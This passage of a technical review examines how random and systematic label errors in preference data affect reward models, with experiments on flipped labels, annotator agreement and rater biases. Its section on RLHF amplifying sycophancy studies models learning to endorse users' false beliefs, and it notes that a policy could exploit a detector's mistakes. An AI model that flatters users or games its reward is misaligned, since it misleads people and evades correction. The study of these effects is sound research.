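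The corrected reward models also made reinforcement learning more stable. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, policies trained with ordinary reward models drifted away rapidly and erratically late in training, while those trained with the corrected models drifted at a steady rate. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with the corrected models clearly better on harmful prompts but only a little better on helpful ones.

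This method is circular in that the ten models judged the same labels they had learned from. If the annotators favoured long answers, the models probably did too, and they would give a low strength to correct labels that favoured a short answer. Flipping those labels would reinforce the bias. GPT-4's agreement is some evidence that most of the flipped labels were wrong, but GPT-4 may share some of the same biases.

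### Do the two results conflict?

Wang and colleagues flipped pairs on which ten models, on average, contradicted the label. These were not close calls. The close calls in their data are the pairs with a strength near zero, most of which fall in the third and fourth tenths. "Lowest margin" can therefore mean either group, depending on whether the researcher sorts by the signed margin or by its absolute size.

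Wu calls the pairs in the hard swap ambiguous, which suggests that the absolute size of the margin was used, but does not confirm this or say which model computed the margins. The result is hard to explain on either reading.

If Wu sorted by signed margin, the two experiments flipped largely the same kind of pair but got opposite results. In Wang and colleagues' data, the lowest 30% would contain all the pairs with negative strength and a few just above zero. Flipping the negative pairs' labels makes them agree with the model that did the sorting. If that was Wu's clean model, a reward model trained on the flipped labels should have ranked the test pairs much as the clean model did, instead of reversing 40% of them.

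If Wu sorted by absolute size, the flipped pairs were ones whose labels were already close to random, and flipping random labels leaves them random. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, provide evidence that the close pairs in HH-RLHF have such labels. They trained one reward model on all their training pairs and sorted the pairs by the absolute difference between the two responses' scores. GPT-4 then judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of them. In the fifth with the largest differences, it did so on more than half, and it agreed with 83% of the original labels.

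Lin and colleagues next trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B on only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences. These models reached about the same test accuracy as models trained on all the pairs, so the closer pairs had added almost nothing. When Lin and colleagues trained on only the closest pairs, accuracy fell below 50%. The labels on those pairs may therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right, in which case flipping them should have improved accuracy a little.

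Dropping close pairs also improved the policies that Lin and colleagues trained with the reward models. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the test data:

| Model | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset | Best subset without the closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

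Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes, and the table gives the best one for each method, so it overstates the gains somewhat. But dropping the closest pairs beat dropping pairs at random at nearly every size. They also report an increase in "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. This is weaker evidence, since the measure can rise simply because the margins have grown.

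The difference in test labels does not resolve the conflict either. Wu tested on the original labels, while Wang and colleagues ran their analysis on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. Ordinary training did better on the original labels in Wang and colleagues' experiments too, so Wu's flips might well have lowered accuracy somewhat. But the 40% figure compares the rankings of two reward models and does not involve test labels.

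The sorting may explain the mismatch. The calculation would predict Wu's pattern if the pairs had been sorted in the opposite order, so that the hard swap flipped the clear-cut ones, but nothing in the paper indicates that this happened. The code, which Wu offers on request, would show how the pairs were sorted. Until someone checks it or repeats the experiment, the hard swap is weak evidence that errors on close calls are especially harmful.

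### Mislabelling and uncertainty

Errors from real uncertainty are less extreme than Wu's flips. Im and Li compare them with random errors using two noise models. In the mislabelling model, each label flips with the same probability ε. The uncertainty model has the same form as the stochastic noise of Gao and colleagues, and the annotator chooses the better response with probability

σ(Δ/ω)

where Δ is the difference between the true rewards of the two responses and ω sets how uncertain the annotator is. When ω is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When ω is 2, a gap of 0.8 gives the better response a 60% chance instead of 69%, and a gap of 3 gives it 82% instead of 95%.

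Like the graded noise of Sun and colleagues, this kind of uncertainty only rescales the scores, so it cannot reverse the order of two responses, whereas uniform flips can when the comparisons are uneven. It can only make the order harder to learn from a limited number of labels.

Im and Li's theory nevertheless predicts about the same harm from both. They convert each value of ω into an equivalent flip rate and prove the same guarantee for it, apart from a correction that shrinks as the model's internal representation gains dimensions and is negligible at Llama's 4,096.

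The equivalence depends on the assumption that prompts form two clusters in the representation. With thousands of dimensions, almost every prompt in a cluster lies at about the same angle from the cluster's centre, so the prompts are all about equally hard. An uncertain annotator then makes errors at nearly the same rate across them, so the errors are nearly random. The theory doesn't apply to a dataset that mixes very easy pairs with very hard ones.

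Im and Li also expect their guarantee to hold when each example has its own flip probability, with the average replacing ε. This is plausible if the probabilities are unrelated to what the examples contain. In Wu's targeted conditions, the probabilities depended entirely on the examples' content, so an average flip rate of 30% would not describe those conditions. Im and Li expect more harm when someone arranges a limited number of errors in the worst possible way.

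Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on the two sets of questions about a model's dispositions, one on trades and one on safety precautions. They raised the mislabelling rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points, chose matching values of ω, and averaged ten runs for each of three training losses. They report that, under both kinds of noise, accuracy withstood more mislabelling on the trade questions than on the safety questions, where it soon began to fall almost in a straight line. These questions have fixed answers and few errors in the original labels, so they are a cleaner test than HH-RLHF but less like open-ended conversation.

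How hard a pair is also depends on the model. On the safety questions, the distance between the two answers was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. With mislabelled data, Llama-3.2-3B lost the most accuracy and the instruction-tuned model lost the least. A pair that is close for one model may therefore be clear-cut for another, which is another reason it matters which model computed Wu's margins.

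### Labels that are wrong by one step

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained their reward model on HelpSteer2 labels that they had moved one step up or down the seven-step scale. The table sets its accuracy on two benchmarks beside the results for arbitrary labels:

| Labels changed | RewardBench, one-step shift | RewardBench, arbitrary label | RM-Bench, one-step shift | RM-Bench, arbitrary label |
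|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label had no clear effect on accuracy, while replacing half of them with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 8.6 points. The share of wrong labels therefore predicts poorly how much accuracy falls, unless one also knows how wrong those labels are.

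A one-step shift changes which response a label favors only when the pair is close. It can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it can never reverse a preference. An arbitrary label favors the wrong response three times out of seven, even when the other response is much better. The shifts are thus a mild form of error that depends on how close the pair is, and the reward model could tolerate them because the labels on the other pairs still favored the better response.

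Afsharrad and colleagues give a different explanation. Their method learns thresholds that separate the seven steps, and they argue that these thresholds compensate for a systematic bias in the labels. But the shifts went up and down equally often, so there was no consistent bias to compensate for. They also did not train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the shifted labels, so their results don't show whether the thresholds made a difference.

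Accuracy in RewardBench's Reasoning category was 72.6% with three quarters of the labels shifted but 88.1% with all of them shifted, so small differences in the table mean little. In Chat Hard, where the pairs are more difficult, shifting every label lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 69.3%, which could also be chance. Replacing only half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered it more, to 63.6%.

### Which measures suffer

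Suppose that a dataset is half close pairs, on which careful annotators split 55 to 45, and half clear-cut pairs, on which they split 95 to 5. An experimenter can flip 20% of the labels in two ways, either at random or by flipping 40% of the close pairs and none of the others. The number of errors is the same, but their effects differ:

| | No flips | 20% of all labels | 40% of close pairs only |
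|---|---|---|---|
| Better response's share of labels, close pairs | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| Better response's share of labels, clear-cut pairs | 95% | 77% | 95% |
| Labels needed for close pairs | – | 2.8 times | 25 times |

Errors on close pairs should do less harm to overall accuracy and to the average margin, because the reward model can still learn the clear distinctions from clean labels. Random flips, by contrast, would lower the margin on clear-cut pairs from 3 to 1.22. Errors on close pairs make the model worse at fine distinctions, but its accuracy on an ordinary test set with many easy pairs would barely drop.

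The ability to tell apart responses of similar quality matters most in Best-of-N with a large N and late in reinforcement learning, when the reward model has to choose among fairly good responses. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on pairs from the middle of the quality ranking often failed to improve Best-of-N choices, though those pairs were less informative as well as more error-prone. Lin and colleagues got better results by dropping close pairs, which suggests that developers can lose little by discarding such labels when they are mostly noise, though accurate labels on the same pairs might still be very valuable.

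Comparisons at equal error rates have not shown that errors from uncertainty do more harm than random ones. In Gao and colleagues' summarisation and dialogue experiments, random and difficulty-dependent errors lowered the policy's win rate by about the same amount, and difficulty-dependent errors were easier to filter out. The exception is Wu's hard swap, in which every label on a close pair was wrong. Uncertainty alone can't push the error rate on such pairs above one half; the annotator would also need some reason to prefer the worse response, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer when unsure.

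## What happens when errors keep favouring one kind of response?

Directional errors should do more harm than random ones at the same rate, because they can make most of the labels wrong for some comparisons, as the habit of picking longer answers did in the 10,000-pair example. A direct test would add each kind of error to the same preference labels at the same rate and compare the resulting reward models. Several recent experiments come close. One makes many comparisons at equal rates, but in simulated robots. Others add patterned errors to language-model data, but either the pattern favours neither response or there is no version with uniformly random errors for comparison.

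### Patterned errors in simulated robots

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied robots that learn a task from comparisons instead of a hand-written reward. A simulated robot tries out movements, a teacher compares pairs of short recordings of them, and a reward model trained on those labels with the Bradley-Terry loss supplies the reward. The teacher was a script that knew the true reward and always preferred the recording with the higher total, so every label was correct at first. The researchers then flipped 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the labels, either uniformly or in one of these patterns:

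- Similarity noise affects pairs whose recordings resemble each other. The researchers measured resemblance on the raw recordings or on a compressed summary from a neural network.
- Magnitude noise affects pairs that differ greatly in one physical quantity, such as the torque (turning force) in the robot's joints.
- Margin noise affects the pairs that the reward model currently scores as most nearly equal.
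- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise.
- Adversarial noise affects the pairs on which the wrong label comes closest to what the reward model already predicts.

The measure of success was the return, the total true reward that the robot earns in one attempt at the task. Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped are legged robots, and Button Press is a task for a robot arm. The table gives the mean return over five runs with 30% of the labels flipped:

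| Errors | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 | 2,782 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 | 3,477 |
| Similarity (raw recordings) | 517 | 381 | 214 | 1,306 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 | 865 |
| Margin and similarity | 369 | 295 | 156 | 1,124 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 | 714 |

Across all four error rates, patterned errors led to a lower return than uniform errors in 65 of the 96 comparisons on legged robots. The result depended heavily on the robot, as patterned errors were worse in 30 of 32 comparisons for HalfCheetah but only 11 of 32 for Walker. Returns also varied a good deal between runs. With uniform errors, Walker's mean return was 363 and the standard deviation was 177, so a gap of 100 in the table could be chance.

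### Why some patterns are harder to remove

The results in the table come from RIME, a leading method for learning from noisy preferences, which tries to remove wrong labels during training. It compares each label with the reward model's own prediction, keeps the labels that match the prediction, and flips those that strongly contradict it. This works when wrong labels have a much higher loss than right ones. On a pair that the model correctly gives a margin of 3, the right label has a loss of 0.05 and the wrong one a loss of 3.05, so a threshold can separate them. On a pair with a margin of zero, both labels have a loss of 0.69, so RIME can't use the loss to identify the wrong one.

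Li and colleagues suggest that magnitude noise is easy to handle because, when the wrong labels all fall on pairs with a large contrast in torque, RIME can recognise the whole group, and more errors give it more examples to learn from. This fits the results on Walker, where magnitude noise led to a higher return than uniform noise at every rate. It also fits Button Press, where the contrast was in how far the robot's hand moved. With 40% of labels flipped, the return there was 2,907 for magnitude noise and 1,238 for uniform noise. It fits HalfCheetah less well, because the return at 40% was 114 with magnitude noise and 309 with uniform noise.

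Margin noise puts the errors where RIME has the least information. With 40% of labels flipped, the return on HalfCheetah was 2 under margin noise, which means the robot had learned almost nothing, and 309 under uniform flips. Margin noise matches Wu's hard swap if Wu sorted pairs by the absolute size of the margin, and the HalfCheetah return gives some support to Wu's result.

Margin noise can be so damaging because the reward model may give two recordings nearly equal scores early in training, before it has learned what separates them, even if one is clearly better. Flipping a label removes support for the correct scores in proportion to the pair's true margin, which can be large while the model's own margin is near zero. The scripted teacher's labels were all correct before flipping, so the model had the most left to learn from those pairs. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, the labels on the closest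 pairs seem to have been almost random before any were flipped.

Some wrong labels also do more harm than others. Li and colleagues argue that confusing similar recordings, which they call similarity noise, does little harm because such recordings usually earn similar rewards. With 40% of labels flipped, the return on Walker was 360 under similarity noise and 120 under uniform noise. The robot-arm tasks showed the opposite. With only 10% of labels flipped, the return on Hammer was 1,378 under similarity noise and 4,058 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues describe similarity noise as milder on these tasks, but in their own results it gave a lower return than uniform noise at every rate for both Hammer and Button Press. Perhaps two recordings of an arm can look almost the same but differ in an important detail, such as whether the hand has reached the button.

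Hybrid noise was usually the hardest to learn from. For the version that combines margin and magnitude, the researchers tried several weightings of the two and kept what they call the optimum for each robot and error rate. If "optimum" means the most damaging weighting, the results for this version are close to a worst case.

According to the paper's abstract, methods without denoising outperformed RIME in most settings. RIME failed to come first among four methods in 94% of the settings for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than chance on HalfCheetah and better than chance on Walker and Quadruped.

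### Errors from a model acting as teacher

Li and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models that can read images, and compared its errors with uniform errors at the same rate. One task was CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, mislabelled 45.8% of the pairs. Uniform errors at that rate leave only 8% of each majority's lead. The return was −2,237 with uniform errors and −201 with the model's own errors, where closer to zero is better. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so the reward model could still learn that a large tilt is bad.

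The advantage disappeared at low error rates. The 32-billion-parameter model mislabelled 7% of the pairs, and its labels led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for uniform errors. The researchers ran the larger models with only one random seed, so this comparison is weak evidence either way. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, no teacher's labels produced a robot that succeeded. Still, the CartPole result shows that labels with an error rate of nearly 50% can be useful if the errors fall on pairs where they do little harm.

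None of the scripted patterns, including similarity and margin noise, is designed to favour one kind of movement. Under the paper's general definition, the chance of a flip is the same whichever recording comes first, and a flip reverses the label whichever recording won.

Magnitude noise is less clear. Its formula gives a flip probability of (1 + d)/(2 + d) when the first recording's torque is larger by d, and one minus that when the second recording's is larger. A difference of 1 gives 67% in one order and 33% in the other, which contradicts the paper's assumption that order doesn't matter. The formula would also flip half of all labels on average, so the experiments at 10 to 40% noise must have used it in some other way, for example to choose which pairs to flip.

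Label errors can favour one kind of response even when the rule for choosing which labels to flip does not. Each flip marks the worse recording as the better one, so if high-torque movements are usually worse, flipping the labels on pairs with a large difference in torque biases the data towards high torque. Adversarial noise goes further by adding wrong labels that agree with the model, which repeatedly reinforces its current mistakes.

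### Flips that depend on the features of a pair

Label errors in language-model data can also come to favour one kind of response. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) corrupted two preference datasets using a logistic formula that scored each pair from the length of its responses, their perplexity (how surprising the text is to a language model) and their reward margin. They adjusted the formula until the desired share of pairs scored above 0.8, then flipped the labels of only those pairs.

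The rule that selects which labels to flip uses only averages and absolute differences, such as the mean length of the two responses and the gap between their lengths. Its output is the same whichever response the annotator chose, so the rule itself favours neither longer nor shorter responses. The flips can still make the data favour shorter ones. Suppose the rule selects pairs with a large gap in length, and the longer response wins 60% of them. After the flips, the longer response wins only 40% of those pairs.

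Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, with DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with much larger differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They measured accuracy on test pairs with unflipped labels. If the model had learned the flipping rule perfectly, it would rank the test pairs that fit the rule the wrong way round. With a clean accuracy of a and a flip rate of η, its accuracy would then be

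a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

provided that the rule selects the same share of test pairs as of training pairs. The table compares this prediction with the actual results:

| Flip rate | HH_Golden, measured | HH_Golden, if the model learned the rule | UltraFeedback, measured | UltraFeedback, if the model learned the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 68.2% | – |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
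| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

The measured accuracy stays within 4.4 points of the prediction. The model evidently learned a rule from the flips and applied it to new pairs. Random flips can't teach such a rule, because nothing in a pair predicts whether its label is wrong. Accuracy also falls from the start of the curve. At a 20% flip rate, the model kept 69% of its above-chance accuracy on HH_Golden and 47% on UltraFeedback.

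Kong and colleagues flipped labels uniformly in Golden HH, which appears to be the same dataset, so their results allow a rough comparison. With 40% of labels flipped, their reward model was still 86.3% accurate, against 58.6% here. Their model was about seven times larger, and they did not train it with DPO, so the pattern of the flips may not explain the whole gap.

The quality of the policy's responses fell at a lower flip rate than accuracy did. On HH_Golden, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's 87% of the time with no labels flipped and 34% of the time with 10% flipped. Training on the corrupted labels had made the policy worse than no training, although its accuracy was still 93.5%. On UltraFeedback the win rate fell from 67% to 56% at a 20% flip rate and then rose to 65% at 30%, so a single win rate from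 this experiment is weak evidence.

Xu and colleagues propose a method that estimates the chance ε that a particular label is flipped and trains with the loss

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If ε is above one half, training pushes the margin the other way, which in effect corrects the label. On HH_Golden, accuracy stayed above 98% at every flip rate. The test was a favourable one, because the researchers had produced the flips with a logistic formula and the method looked for a logistic formula, though it could use only the length features.

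The method would not correct a bias towards long responses, because its estimate of ε can't depend on which response won. It can learn that labels on long responses are unreliable, but not that they favour the longer response.

### Flips that are likelier for one label

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tests a different kind of asymmetry. Its data are single responses labelled "good" or "bad" depending on whether a score, such as helpfulness, exceeds a threshold. In the asymmetric runs, 10% of one label and 20% of the other are flipped. The errors therefore favour one label rather than a kind of response, and they can't favour a position on the screen because the responses aren't paired.

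Let g be the chance that the correct label for a response is "good", a the share of good labels that turn bad, and b the share of bad labels that turn good. The recorded label is then "good" with probability

(1 − a − b)g + b

As long as a and b add up to less than one, a response with a higher g still has a higher recorded share. Unequal a and b have the same effect as a marker who is equally strict or lenient with every response. With a at 20% and b at 10%, differences in recorded share are 70% as large as differences in g, the same as when each label flips 15% of the time.

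The results match this closely. They give the share of the variation in the true labels that the model explains (R²):

| Good labels flipped | Bad labels flipped | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 0.321 | 0.464 | 0.779 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.334 | 0.465 | 0.777 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.317 | 0.462 | 0.782 |

The paper attributes this stability to its training method, SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning and ignores the share of labels that fit worst. But the asymmetric runs include no ordinary reward model, and the formula suggests that one would have remained stable too.

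Errors that favour long answers would flip good labels more often on short answers than on long ones. SelectiveRM might well miss those errors, because similar responses would carry the same wrong label and appear to confirm it. The paper acknowledges that its method may fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern.

### Comparisons at the same error rate

The common summary is that reward models tolerate random errors but not directional ones. Testing this on language models requires comparing random and directional errors at the same rate in the same data, and none of these experiments fully does so. Gao and colleagues matched error rates, as did Wu, but neither study injected errors designed to favour one kind of response. The flips used by Xu and colleagues can come to favour one kind of response, but their main results include no run with uniform flips. The asymmetric flips in *Optimal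 Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* do not change the ranking. For language models, these experiments therefore support the summary only indirectly, and the argument that directional errors do more harm relies mainly on the arithmetic.

By the same arithmetic, pairwise accuracy would probably also be a poor measure for such a test. The length bias in the 10,000-pair example reverses preferences only between responses of nearly equal quality, so accuracy on correct test labels might fall very little. The bias should have a larger effect when a developer uses the reward model to choose responses or train a language model.

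### How policy training enlarges a learned bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a bias in the labels reaches the policy. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Suppose that a user remarks that six minutes is enough for a firm egg yolk. Some responses agree, and others correct the mistake. A mixed pair sets an agreeing response against a correcting one, and only mixed pairs can teach a reward model to score one group above the other. The bias on a prompt is the average over its mixed pairs of

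log[P(agreeing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred)]

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this bias equals the average score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. For example, if errors shift an even split to 53 to 47 in favour of agreeing on every pair that contains one response of each kind, the log-odds rise by 0.12, and so does the reward advantage of the agreeing responses.

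Reinforcement learning acts on this advantage. With β again as the penalty for moving away from the starting model (the paper uses 1/β), the ideal trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

The share of agreeing responses then changes by

Cov(agreement, e^(reward/β)) / Z

where agreement is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one, and Z is the average of e^(reward/β) over the starting model's responses. The covariance is positive if agreeing responses have larger weights on average than correcting ones, and its sign decides whether training makes the policy more or less sycophantic. When the penalty is strong, the weights are nearly proportional to the rewards, so the sign depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

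In the simplest case, the two groups have the same spread of scores and differ only by the advantage of 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by e^(0.12/β):

| Penalty β | Agreeing share if it starts at 50% | Agreeing share if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 73% |

When β is 1 and the starting model agrees with the false belief half the time, the trained policy agrees with it 53% of the time, the same rate at which the biased annotators chose the agreeing response. Weaker penalties raise the policy's rate far above the annotators'. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, the trained policy never does either, because training only reweights responses that the model already produces.

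Best-of-N amplifies the bias less. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 64 responses raises the share of agreeing responses from 50% to about 57%. Shapira and colleagues derive the corresponding rule, in which a response's weight depends on the rank of its score, not on the size of the gaps between scores.

The strength of training can determine whether the share of agreeing responses rises or falls. Suppose that all correcting responses score 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and 10% score 0.5. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and training with β at 1 reduces their share from 50% to 47%. With stronger training, at a β of 0.1, the few high-scoring responses dominate and the share rises to 94%, although a developer who checked only average scores would expect it to fall.

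Rare but strong preferences also matter when the bias first forms. Suppose that agreeing responses win 57% of the labels on nine of every ten mixed pairs but only 1% on the tenth, where the mistake is obvious. They win 51.4% of all labels, yet their average log-odds of winning is −0.21, which favours correction.

Random errors can undo this protection. Flipping a random 20% of the labels changes the shares to 54.2% and 20.6% and raises the average log-odds to 0.02, slightly in favour of agreement. No pair's majority changes, but the flips weaken the strong preference far more than the mild ones. The calculation assumes that annotators compare each agreeing response only with the same correcting response, so that the scores can match the log-odds exactly. Under that assumption, random errors can push a reward model towards sycophancy even though the errors themselves don't favour agreement.

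Shapira and colleagues prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a positive bias still produces a positive reward gap if the bias is large enough relative to the model's average error in predicting the outcomes of mixed pairs. The condition is strict. If every outcome has a probability between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.12 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about one percentage point.

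They also measured the reward gap in existing public reward models. They took factual questions and added either a tentative wrong answer from the user or a follow-up challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the responses that endorsed the mistake a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

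On prompts where the gap favoured agreement, Best-of-N chose sycophantic responses more often as N grew, and on the other prompts it chose them less often. This confirms that selection follows the reward, but it doesn't show that annotators caused the gap. The researchers added no errors to the labels, and a reward model could also prefer agreeing responses because of some feature of their style. In a separate comparison across all prompts, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

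To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of agreeing responses on prompts that contain a false belief. In the simplest case the penalty is 0.12, the size of the advantage. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test the method. The method also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during reinforcement learning.

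They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Using separate annotators would weaken this effect but might not remove the bias, because some raters may also favour a supportive answer to someone else's mistake.

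## Are the errors in real preference data random or systematic?

Real preference data almost certainly contains both kinds of error, but nobody has measured the proportions. Annotators disagree with experts or researchers on roughly 20 to 40% of pairs, and much of that disagreement comes from close calls and differing tastes. The labels also follow patterns, such as a preference for answers formatted as lists, though some of these patterns may reflect real quality rather than error.

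### How often annotators disagree

Gao and colleagues collected published noise rates for preference labels, counting a label as noisy if it contradicts a trusted reference such as the judgement of domain experts. Only one entry is for human annotators, crowd workers on MT-Bench, whose labels were noisy 19 to 37% of the time. The other entries are for machine labelers. Language models that judge responses against written principles had rates from 15% on MT-Bench to about 41% on a dataset from Meta, and reward models had rates from 21% on TL;DR to 37% on the same Meta dataset.

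The noise rates of language-model judges were presumably measured against the human labels in each dataset. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the rate was 28 to 30%. If a person had mislabelled a pair and the judge picked the better response, that would then count as the judge's error.

The agreement figure usually cited for HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's paper on the dataset, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of choices, a rate they called poor compared with similar projects. They had judged the workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not filter them on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

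OpenAI reported higher agreement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for which it hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had labelled none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. In earlier work on summarising text, even researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

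The number of annotators also matters, because individual habits cancel out only if many people with different habits contribute. About 20 workers produced 80% of Anthropic's data. If that share holds for the 160,800 public training pairs, these workers labelled more than 6,000 pairs each on average, and one worker's preference for long answers would affect about 4% of the dataset.

### What a disagreement rate leaves open

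A 63% agreement rate doesn't mean that 37% of the labels are wrong. That would follow only if every pair had a right answer and the researchers always found it. Suppose instead that researchers and annotators each err independently with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

At 63% agreement, the error rate e is about 24%. But agreement could also be this low without any mistakes. If careful people's preferences split 75 to 25 on every pair, two of them would agree 62.5% of the time.

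| Assumption | Share of annotators' labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Every pair has a right answer, and researchers always find it | 37% |
| Every pair has a right answer, and both groups err equally often | 24% |
| No pair has a right answer, and careful people split about 75 to 25 | 0% |

Wu infers from the same 63% that HH-RLHF has a baseline noise rate of 10 to 15%, without showing the calculation. If every pair had a right answer and errors were independent, that rate would mean the researchers were wrong 31 to 34% of the time. Wu's estimate is more plausible if many pairs have no clear winner.

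Agreement can also hide errors, because annotators who share a bias make the same mistakes. The 77.3% agreement among OpenAI's second group of contractors could mean that they judged more accurately than Anthropic's workers, or that they shared more biases.

### Patterns in what annotators choose

Research on human preference labels repeatedly finds two patterns. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that labels in preference datasets correlate with response length, and annotators generally favour longer responses. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in existing human preference data that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views.

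Annotators who prefer longer responses, or responses that agree with the user, are not necessarily making errors. A longer response may contain information the user needs, and a response that agrees with the user is correct when the user is right. To call either preference a bias, researchers have to show that annotators favor length or agreement even when it doesn't improve the response.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each one, a language model rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to show more of the feature, then rewrote that version without the feature, so that both versions were model rewrites. For every feature except vagueness, three people compared the two versions for each question, and the majority decided. The vagueness pairs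 had a separate human evaluation. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three commercial language models acting as judges compared the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They disagreed least on lists, about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the commercial judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

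That even split is compatible with the finding that people favour responses that match the user's views, because the two tests measured different things. A typical flattering version in the experiment praised the user's question effusively, which is easier to recognise as flattery than agreement with an opinion. The participants were also judging replies to somebody else's opinion, so the experiment didn't test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about annotators who hold the belief themselves.

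### How much of the models' taste comes from the labels

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several public preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs to see whether annotators favoured the same features. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

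The second figure, 54.4%, is close to an even split. If a quarter of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, its standard error would be 2 percentage points, and it would be about two standard errors from 50%.

The researchers also measured how strongly each feature correlated with a response being preferred in the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices, so people on average slightly disliked the features that the models rewarded. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs.

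Jargon is an example of a bias that a reward model can learn from labels that are mostly correct. In the Skywork pairs, responses with jargon tended to win, but on the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people liked it less. This is probably because jargon in ordinary responses often accompanies something useful, such as detail or expertise. Annotators could have been right to choose those responses, and the reward model could still have learned to reward the jargon instead of the detail. In that case, cleaning the labels would not remove the bias, because no label is wrong. The model needs pairs in which the response with more jargon does not also have more useful detail.

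Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs of this kind to the training data, making each new losing response by rewriting the original loser to show the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. It rose by about 4 points for flattery and about 5 for lists, where the models had already matched people's preferences or leaned less towards the feature than people did. Training data can therefore change which responses a reward model scores highly. The experiment doesn't establish that the original labels caused the models' preferences, though, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on data without the imbalance. Some of the preference could come from the language models they used to build the reward models.

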